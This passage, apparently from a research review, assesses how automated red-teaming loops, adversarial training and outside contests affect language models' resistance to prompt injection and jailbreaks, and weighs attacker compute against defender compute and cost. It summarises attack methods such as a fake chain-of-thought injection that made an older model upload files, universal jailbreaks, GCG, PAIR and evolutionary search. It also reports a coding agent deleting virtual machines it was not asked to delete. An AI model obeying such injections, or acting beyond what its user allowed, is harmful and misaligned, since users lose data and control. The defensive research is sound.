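Much of the spread in attack success rates probably comes from how the researchers chose the attacks. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 attacks, of which 900 never work and 100 work half the time. The success rate per attempt against the same model is 5% on the whole set and 50% on the strongest hundred. The test on the stronger half is similar to measuring only the strongest hundred, while the 4% and 0.05% figures are averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including the poor ones.

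Direct injections also seem easier to resist than indirect ones. A direct injection arrives in one message and contradicts another that clearly ranks higher, so the model only has to compare two labelled instructions. An indirect injection is inside a web page or file that the model needs for its task, so the model has to use the facts in it while ignoring any instructions.

Some of the attackers were also more familiar to GPT-5.6 than others. It had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, whereas GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could still query GPT-5.6 while developing an attack in the competition scenarios, but its weights had not adapted to the new model. This can matter a lot, as in Diao and colleagues' experiment, where each defender failed far more often against the attacker from its own round than against the one from the round before.

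The 0% against human attacks is a static result. People wrote those attacks in late 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed, and they had no chance to revise them. (One attack did count as a success at first, but it turned out to be a grading error.)

Other features of the tests make GPT-5.6 look worse than it is. Wallace and colleagues note that some test cases are ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which can keep any model from a perfect score. They also ran the competition scenarios without a real product's outer safeguards.

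The 50% to 89% range is therefore the best guide to how well GPT-5.6 would resist a strong attack of an unfamiliar kind. The range is wide, and an email assistant that failed against even 11% of such attacks would need other protection.

All these results also come from models at roughly a high reasoning setting, which uses more reasoning than most ChatGPT replies do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the version that went into ChatGPT in August, covers the lowest setting. At that setting, the model resisted every injection in a test on connected services such as email. But GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 99.8% on this test, so the test is too easy to show whether GPT-5.6 is less resistant with less reasoning.

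### Capability and over-refusal

A model could resist injections by becoming less useful, for example by ignoring everything it reads in files.

Wallace and colleagues tested the model's general capabilities and designed tasks to detect over-refusal. They report that capabilities were unaffected and conclude that the model became better at resisting malicious instructions without refusing legitimate requests by default. They give no figures for either check, so readers can't tell how large a loss the tests could have detected. MixAT's results are a reason for caution, because hardened models with nearly identical scores on a knowledge test differed greatly in how many harmless requests they answered.

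OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, provides some indirect evidence. In biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models) avoided over-refusal on 98.9% of harmless requests, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5. As a coding agent, it also went beyond users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did, for example by deleting virtual machines that the user hadn't named. This is a fault, but it makes general caution an unlikely explanation for the model's resistance to injections.

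Neither result measures the most relevant kind of over-refusal, where the agent ignores text in a tool result that the user wanted it to act on.

### How much credit the loop deserves

GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in training data, general ability and probably much else. The cleanest way to measure the loop's contribution would be to train a second GPT-5.6 without GPT-Red's attacks and compare the two. OpenAI reports no such comparison, which would be very expensive for a model of this size.

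The system card gives prompt injection scores for several model generations, with 1 being a perfect score. "Connectors" are links to outside services such as email. The second test uses stronger attacks, planted in search results and function call results.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
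| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

By far the largest gain on connectors came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's two accounts disagree on whether it had begun training on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors by then, so it is unclear whether the loop could have caused the gain. According to the paper, this training began with GPT-5.2, so the attacks may have contributed. The announcement dates it to GPT-5.3, which would mean something else removed most of the weakness in connectors before the trained attackers were used.

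The disagreement also affects the competition scenarios, where OpenAI's comparison starts with GPT-5.3. By either account, every model in that series had already trained on attacks from some version of the attacker, so the steady fall in ASR can't show how training on such attacks compares with training on none. The direct injection tests do compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which had learned the instruction hierarchy without any trained attackers. GPT-5.6 did better on all six tests. Five used attacks from OpenAI's own attackers, and the sixth used attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to persuade a model to grant access without the password.

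Greater capability alone probably doesn't explain the gains. Terra and Luna are cheaper and less capable than Sol, yet Terra scored higher than Sol on search and function calls, and Luna came close. Gemini 2.0 Flash had earlier become more vulnerable to one kind of attack as it became more capable. But the three GPT-5.6 models may share improvements besides GPT-Red's attacks, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the red-teaming loop.

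Two further results give more direct evidence about the cause. GPT-5.6 became more resistant during a single training run, so differences between generations can't explain that rise, but some of the many other tasks in the run may have helped. In the smaller self-play experiment, Wallace and colleagues changed only the attacker, and the defender that trained against a learning attacker ended up the most robust. This is the strongest evidence that the loop improves robustness, but it covers only direct injections and a smaller model.

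The paper also includes examples of older and newer models' responses to the same planted text. In one, a search result contains what looks like the agent's own reasoning, along with a fake system rule that requires uploading files to an outside address. GPT-5.1 uploads the files. GPT-5.6 writes in its reasoning that the tool result contains strange injected instructions, then continues the task. In several other examples, it also identifies the planted text as an injection before ignoring it. One would expect this if training had taught the model to recognise such attacks, but the examples don't show whether it recognises the attempt to take control or only features typical of GPT-Red's writing.

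The loop probably caused a substantial part of the improvement, especially against attacks that its own attackers discovered, such as the fake chain-of-thought. The evidence isn't good enough to estimate how large that part is.

### Injection results for newer models

OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged over all of GPT-Red's queries. The 96.23% figure is consistent with GPT-5.6's attack success rate (ASR) of just under 4%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

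These averages are so high that the differences look small when expressed as resistance percentages. The attack success rate for indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. OpenAI dropped the tests on connectors, search and function calls because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them.

Models in the same family can differ in how well they resist attacks. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol, another model in the GPT-6 family, scored 99.99% on direct injections but 97.13% on indirect ones. If both models took the same test, indirect injections succeed against GPT-6 Sol about 14 times as often as against Astra.

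A model's resistance to prompt injection can depend heavily on the setting. The blog Superalign reproduces results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026 that Anthropic has since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, no injection succeeded within 200 attempts, with or without additional safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Testing the model only as a coding agent would have missed this weakness.

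Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives no comparable attack success rates.

### Whether the gains carry over to jailbreaks

A jailbreak usually comes from the user, who is entitled to give instructions, so teaching a model whose instructions to follow does little to prevent it. GPT-5.6's results suggest that its training on prompt injections didn't carry over to jailbreaks.

To test jailbreaks, OpenAI uses attackers that converse with the model over several turns and change tactics in response to its replies. It reports a worst-case score, for which the model must avoid giving harmful help in all of a given number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5, although it was much better at resisting injections. The August version also performed about as well as its predecessors.

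OpenAI calls these results directional rather than definitive, because it was still changing the test and the scores vary more as the number of attempts rises. The researchers had also trained GPT-Red less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks than on injections. The comparison therefore shows only that training mostly on injections produced no visible benefit against jailbreaks, not that a loop would fail against them.

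GPT-5.6 also answered harmless biology questions more often, which may have had the opposite effect. The table shows how often three models behaved acceptably in that area.

| Requests about biology | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk, reply not unsafe | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Dual use, reply not unsafe | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless, no over-refusal | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

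"Dual-use" information has both legitimate and dangerous applications. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, the model became far more willing to answer harmless requests and slightly more likely to answer the others unsafely. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 specifically on cases near the boundary where earlier models erred in either direction. This shift could have hidden any small gain in robustness from the injection training.

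Astra did improve on jailbreaks. OpenAI tested it on a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that GPT-Red and other attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had not used for training. Astra refused most of them, and OpenAI takes this as a sign that its robustness training worked.

The older models refused fewer attacks, but that comparison exaggerates the progress, as a regression test would, because the attackers had targeted those models. The multi-turn test is more convincing because its attackers can adapt to whichever model they face. OpenAI also kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too.

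OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a separate set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new training techniques for making the model itself more robust. The gains are therefore stronger evidence that training aimed at jailbreaks can improve resistance to them than that resistance to injections carries over to jailbreaks. OpenAI also reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the improvement.

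The filters around GPT-5.6 worked better against a known jailbreak than against a new one. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 processor searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak, so the attack hardly reduced its skill. With blocking on, it solved 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the filters.

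The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, then tested the system over several rounds and found new universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. The 0% result for one attack therefore did not predict how the system would handle others. The institute had access that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors replies. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

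### Training on old attacks and testing on later ones

Academic researchers can run the controlled comparison that is missing for production models. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) splits published jailbreaks by date, trains on the techniques in earlier ones and tests on later ones. This is a stricter test than a random split, which could put later refinements of a test attack in the training data.

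The researchers hypothesized that most new jailbreaks recombine old techniques. They used language models to extract attack "skills" from 32 papers published over two years, then reduced these to a dictionary of basic skills. A skill might be setting up a fictional scene or splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. They could describe later attacks fairly well as combinations of a few earlier skills, and the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

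Training models on many different combinations of these skills, instead of on complete attacks, made them substantially better at resisting attacks they had not seen, including multi-turn jailbreaks, and over-refusal stayed low. Robustness depended on the range of skills covered as well as the number of examples. This agrees with the experiment on PISmith and RL-Hammer, where the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence.

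If the hypothesis is right, a loop can prepare a model for attacks nobody has written yet, provided its attackers cover enough of the basic skills. Ma and colleagues' analysis of RedDarwin is consistent with this, since the strongest evolved attacks often combined familiar mechanisms in unusual ways. The fake chain-of-thought attack is a possible counterexample. It worked almost every time on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had already trained to resist injections, so either the earlier training data lacked one of the attack's components or the combination was new enough to defeat the defence.

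The hypothesis is also hard to refute. With a general enough dictionary, a researcher could describe nearly any attack as a combination of old skills, even one that would still work on a model that had learned to resist those skills. The drop in successful attacks after training is therefore stronger evidence than the descriptions. But that evidence covers only techniques that researchers published within a couple of years of one another, and attackers outside that community may use techniques that differ more from these.

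### Results from outside testers

Almost all the figures for GPT-5.6 and Astra come from OpenAI, which built the models, wrote most of the attacks and chose what to publish. Even the UK institute's findings appear in OpenAI's report, though OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate them.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models that draws on automated attacks and a community of more than 23,000 human red-teamers. One of its 17 benchmarks covers indirect prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of the results, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the figure for Kimi.

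| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |

Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. The accounts include no injection figure for OpenAI's models, so these results neither confirm nor contradict what OpenAI reports.

Gemini's 2.3% and GPT-5.6's nearly 4% are not directly comparable, because Gray Swan counts a success anywhere within 15 attacks, while OpenAI averages over single attempts. If attempts were independent, an ASR of 4% per attempt would become 46% within 15 attempts, and Astra's 0.21% would become about 3%. The converted figures still can't be used to rank the companies, because they come from different attacks and scenarios.

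The gap between Gemini and Nemotron is too large to come from small differences in method, so some current models do resist injections they didn't help create far better than others. The tracker doesn't test why. Google trains Gemini on attacks from its own continuous search, which may well explain part of the gap, but Gemini also differs from Nemotron in size, training data and many other ways.

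Gray Swan funds its own public tests, controls what it publishes and lets others examine the results. It also runs private evaluations for AI developers, and its injection benchmark draws on that research. Some developers may therefore have trained on attacks similar to those in the public test, which would make it easier for their models than for other models.

Another outside benchmark, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, suggests that even the best models are still vulnerable. It tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider covered. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. That claim conflicts with Gray Swan's 2.5%, and PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming results. But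 a model that does well on one collection of injections can still fail in a longer task with other tools, as GPT-5.6's results on held-out domains also show.

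## What happens when attackers adapt to the hardened model

A released model stays the same until its developer updates it, so attackers can search for weaknesses in a fixed defence. This gives them an advantage even if both sides have equally good methods.

Suppose there are only two attacks, role-play and translation, and a developer can train a model to resist either one but not both. If the attacker has to commit first, the developer trains against that attack and it always fails. If the developer has to commit first, the attacker picks the other attack and it always succeeds. In the notation of the min-max formula for adversarial training,

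$$\max_{a}\min_{\theta} L(\theta, a)\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\max_{a} L(\theta, a)$$

On the left, the attack *a* comes first and the developer fits the model θ to it, roughly as happens when researchers design a defence around a published set of attacks. On the right, the model comes first, as it does in real use. The damage *L* is always at least as great on the right as on the left.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

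In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) searched for attacks against each of twelve existing defences. Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model on attacks, four add a filter, and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

All the searches repeat the same steps: propose an attack, score the result, keep the promising attempts and revise them. The researchers used four kinds:

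- Gradient-based search uses the model's internals to choose better tokens. The researchers consider it unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, which also received the part of each paper that explained how the defence worked.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts, which it keeps in a grid much like Rainbow Teaming's.
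- Human red-teamers compete for prizes.

For each defence, the researchers picked the searches they thought most likely to work and checked the successful attacks by hand. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The next table shows some results for indirect prompt injection. The researchers first tried one fixed attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for AI agents, and then ran the evolutionary search with up to 800 queries per scenario. Each percentage is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search failed.

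| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini with MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
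| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions anyway. It stopped the fixed attack completely on Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, but the search still succeeded in most scenarios.

The search was least successful against GPT-5 Mini, which spotlighting seems to have helped considerably. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would overcome this too, since results varied a lot between runs and they ran the search only once per scenario. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

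Automated search has also defeated deployed safeguard filters, including Google's Model Armor.

### How the adversarially trained models fared

Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta fine-tuned to resist prompt injections. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. As the table shows, the fine-tuning reduced the fixed attack's success rate to almost zero but lowered the adaptive search's by only four percentage points. The adaptive search needed 37 queries, which is more than twice as many as against the original Llama but still very few.

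The other two trained defences did no better. Reinforcement learning found a successful attack in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data. It also reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers.

These results don't rule out adversarial training in general. Nasr and colleagues compare them to early work on image models, where training on attacks prepared in advance also failed. Those models became meaningfully robust only when training included a search for new attacks against the current model, as in the work of Mądry and colleagues, and then only to the kinds of attack covered by the search. None of the three defences searched for new attacks during training as extensively as a red-teaming loop with a learning attacker does.

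GPT-5.6 falls in between. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, but GPT-5.6 seems to have learned largely from attacks that GPT-Red had already written. GPT-5.6 did far better than these three defences on most of OpenAI's tests, although some held-out attacks still succeeded nearly half the time.

### People against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also invited people to attack several of these defences. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes on 40 challenges, and they beat all of them. The organisers gave extra points for short attacks, so participants had a reason to keep improving an attack after it worked.

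People and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, this compares many people with a single run of the search. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The crowd's result matters more to a developer, because a product with millions of users also faces many attackers, and only one has to succeed. The result also means that a red-teaming loop can stop finding new attacks while people can still find more. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies in the automated search's output, so the search may have been limited to variations on strategies from its language model's training data.

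### The race in compute

An attacker can run a longer search, and a developer can run more rounds of adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each side gains from the extra compute.

The researchers worked mainly with classifiers, such as models that decide whether an email is spam. A classifier's answer is clearly right or wrong, so no judge can distort the result. The models ranged from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters. The attacks, including GCG, added a string of tokens to the input, and the researchers measured how often this turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

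Model size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about a fiftieth of its size. Attack compute had a much more regular effect, with the success rate rising smoothly as the attacker used more, with or without adversarial training.

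In each round of adversarial training, the researchers generated 200 new adversarial examples against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each round required more.

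To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much attack compute it takes to keep the success rate at 2% as the developer trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship is roughly a straight line, which corresponds to

$$C_{\text{attack}} = k\, C_{\text{training}}^{\,s}$$

where *C* is compute, *k* is a constant and *s* is the slope of the line. If *s* were 1, doubling the training would double the attacker's cost. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model size. If *s* were 0.5, for example, the developer would have to quadruple the training to double the attacker's cost. The developer therefore pays proportionally more for each further gain, and if both sides double their compute, the attack success rate goes up.

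The lines for larger models were more favourable to the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacks could eventually take more compute than defence. That is a long extrapolation from experiments on spam filters. Training methods that use less compute might also help the developer, and Howe and colleagues mention methods that perturb a model's internal vectors, such as Xhonneux and colleagues' CAT.

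The slope also doesn't account for how often each side has to repeat its work. A developer trains a model once for all its users, while an attacker may need a new search for every input. In that case, the developer could tolerate a slope below 1 for quite a while. A universal jailbreak reverses this, because the attacker searches once and can then use the result on many requests.

Training also protected models less well when the attack changed. After training on strings at the end of the input, the larger models resisted strings placed slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning. An attacker adapting to the trained model can try placing strings there.

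### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Compute is only part of an attacker's strength. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested how much the attacker model's general ability matters. They fine-tuned 22 open models so that the models no longer refused to write attacks, then paired them with 29 target models in more than 600 combinations. Each attacker used up to four methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench.

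More capable models were better attackers and also harder targets. To measure capability, the researchers used MMLU-Pro, a more difficult relative of MMLU. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* is the target's, the gap between them is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and the median of the researchers' fitted curves predicts an attack success rate of

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.73\,\delta - 0.79)}}$$

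This is the share of requests on which the attacker's best method succeeds within a limited number of attempts. The formula gives these predictions:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

An attacker loses most of its effectiveness once the target is clearly more capable than the attacker. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets predicted the results for newer commercial models from Google and OpenAI quite well.

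This favours the companies with the best models. They can build an attacker from a model as capable as the one they're testing, while most outsiders have to use something weaker. But the advantage shrinks as a model ages. A product that keeps the same model for a year becomes easier to attack as better open models appear.

Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human red-teamers will become less effective once models surpass them. Representing a human attacker by a fixed score, 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, is the weakest part of the study, because people learn from one attack to the next and can use AI models for help.

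General ability is an imperfect measure for models too. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the cause was over-refusal in Llama 2 and adversarial training in Llama 3 8B. The measure may also underrate a model trained specifically to attack, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red.

The pattern may not extend to prompt injections, since all these tests used jailbreaks. In a large contest on indirect prompt injections, the correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and attackers' success against it was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant.

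### Repeated contests between people and models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes that contest, which Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. OpenAI later reused the contest's scenarios to test GPT-Red and GPT-5.6.

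Participants made about 272,000 attack attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although these rates are low, with so many attempts the attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that people were running out of attacks. However, the models didn't change during the contest, so it can't show whether successes would have become rarer if developers had repaired each weakness as people found it.

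Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would often have to guess both. The researchers also gave each company involved, including OpenAI, the successful attacks on its own models, which is another reason to give little weight to GPT-5.6's perfect score on the contest's attacks.

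In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, teams competed in a series of tournaments followed by finals. Some defended models that write code, and others tried to get malicious code out of them. *Reward-based Multi-turn LLM Jailbreak* (Soares, 2025) describes one attacking team's methods. The team's system first probed each defender with several kinds of attack, then used more of its remaining conversations on those that worked. One of these attacks adapted Rainbow Teaming's grid to multi-turn conversations and added a new prompt only if it differed enough from those already in the grid.

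Soares emphasises how quickly attack and defence techniques evolved during the challenge. This makes the challenge closer to real conditions than a contest with fixed models. In every tournament, an attacker who can probe a defender before choosing a method benefits from moving second, but defenders can use one tournament's attacks to prepare for the next.

Gray Swan has run public contests since September 2024. It relaunched its platform, the Arena, in October 2026 with a competition on indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsor the competition, which offers $300,000 in prizes. New scenarios appear every week until 2 November, so attackers also have to keep adapting.

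Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that some open models gave way within minutes in the company's first contest, in 2024. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled participants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. Fredrikson says the companies have since made their models substantially more robust. He adds that attacking agents requires more technical skill than attacking chatbots, so fewer people are able and willing to do it.

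His account is evidence that attacks have become more difficult, although he runs a company that sells security testing. It also shows why the time to a first successful attack is hard to interpret. If a model lasts longer in 2026 than its predecessor did in 2024, the reason may be better training, a harder type of attack or fewer skilled attackers.

### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker who can't search for jailbreaks on a commercial model may be able to develop them on an open one. This avoids query limits and allows gradient-based methods such as GCG, which need access to a model's weights.

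In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) optimised GCG attacks on one small open model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The attacks needed no access to Qwen3-8B's weights and succeeded on 15% of requests within ten steps.

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether human-written attacks transfer between models by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest targets, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

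So simply reusing attacks on weak models poses relatively little danger to a strong one, and its developer learns little from testing it on them. Attacks developed against a model of similar or greater strength are more dangerous. Since these attacks transfer widely, one company's weakness may also affect its competitors, and companies have good reason to share successful attacks with each other.

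Some attacks worked in other scenarios and on other models with hardly any changes. One contest participant made only small edits to a single template and succeeded with it in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can spread the effort of finding such a template over a very large number of uses.

### The argument from cost

Attackers can therefore usually get through if they try for long enough. But a developer may not need to stop every attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that it's enough to make attacks take more effort than they are worth to a realistic attacker, as in ordinary computer security, where engineers judge a system by the effort needed to break it.

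The cost of each successful use of an attack is roughly

$$\frac{S}{n} + \frac{c}{p}$$

Here *S* is the cost of finding the attack, and *n* is the number of times it succeeds before the developer blocks it. Each use costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to find and one cent to send, and works 10% of the time. If it succeeds 10,000 times before the developer blocks it, each success costs $1.10. If it succeeds only 100 times, each success costs $100.10.

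Adversarial training can raise *S* and lower *p*, while monitoring and fast repairs reduce *n*. In the example, a faster repair makes the attack about ninety times as expensive without making the original model any more robust. Contests with fixed models leave out the advantage developers get from responding to attacks. For instance, OpenAI can retrain the agent in its Atlas browser for every user at once, and a company can suspend accounts that send many suspicious requests.

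Developers can also see more of the model, so an attacker such as GPT-Red learns more from each failed attack than an outsider would. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which can then find weaknesses in the next model. But they acknowledge that robustness is far from solved.

Attackers can reduce their effort and risk as well. Someone preparing an indirect prompt injection can test it on their own account and send only the finished version to the victim, so the developer may never connect the failed attempts with the attack. Attackers can also share or sell what they find.

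The compute needed for an attack is one part of *S*, and Ehghaghi and colleagues measured it for several small models. The next table shows the average compute spent per request, in trillions of arithmetic operations, by the time half of all HarmBench requests had drawn a harmful reply. "Templates" means eight known disguises that the attacker picks from at random. "Not reached" means that the attack succeeded on fewer than half of the requests within ten steps.

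| Model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3 4B after safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

A sensible attacker uses the working method that takes the fewest resources. GCG required 20 times as many resources against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, but templates required less than three times as many. A developer who tested only GCG would greatly overestimate the resources an attacker needs.

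The table also shows that later training can make attacks easier. Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages halved the effort needed for the template attack. Qwen3's safety training, which used reinforcement learning, made two of the attacks somewhat harder but made GCG more effective.

All these attacks take far too little time and computing to deter anyone. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed half an hour to an hour on a single processor to run the template attack or PAIR on 200 requests, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. Commercial models are larger and have filters, so attacks on them should take more time and computing, but these figures don't show how much more.

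Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it fails after a day of computing on ordinary hardware, because a determined attacker can easily run that much computation. The two positions differ mainly because they concern different attackers. A cost of $1,000 per success would probably end most attempts to steal one person's shopping history, but it would hardly matter to someone who wants help with a biological weapon and needs to succeed only once.

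Some defences limit what an attack can achieve, so they don't depend on keeping up with attackers. In "plan-then-execute" designs, for example, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so an injected instruction can't add a new one. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because most of the attacks would have been certain to fail. But an agent built this way can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads.

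### Data that would test the argument

Companies could test the argument from cost by measuring the cost per successful attack on each new model. If red-teaming loops are outpacing attackers, that cost should rise from one model to the next, and faster than attackers' tools improve.

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran gives only a very rough idea of this cost. The organisers paid $40,000 in prizes and got 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 for each. That figure leaves out the unpaid time of everyone who won nothing. Successes against the most robust models would also have cost far more than the average.

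In a better test, the company would pay the same team of attackers by the hour to attack each new model and the previous one, with the same tools and instructions. It would record the hours, queries and computing costs up to the first success, including those spent on failed attempts, and then how often the finished attack worked. With a fixed team, the result wouldn't depend on how many volunteers took part. The team should be free to choose its own methods, because the attack that takes the least effort matters most.

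A developer could measure how long its repairs last by recording, for each weakness it fixes, the date of the fix and the date on which someone first gets a variant of the same attack to work again. If the typical interval grew from days to months over several releases, the developer would be getting ahead of attackers, whereas an interval that stayed at a few days would mean it was only keeping up with them. The UK's AI Security Institute quickly found new universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, but these weren't necessarily variants of the ones OpenAI had just blocked, so its results don't show how long OpenAI's repairs lasted.

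Companies would also have to count how many times an attack succeeded before they stopped it, since this is the *n* in the cost formula. They can estimate it by searching past logs once they know what the attack looks like. For indirect prompt injections, the count should include attacks in which the agent's reply showed no sign of a problem, because users are unlikely to report those.
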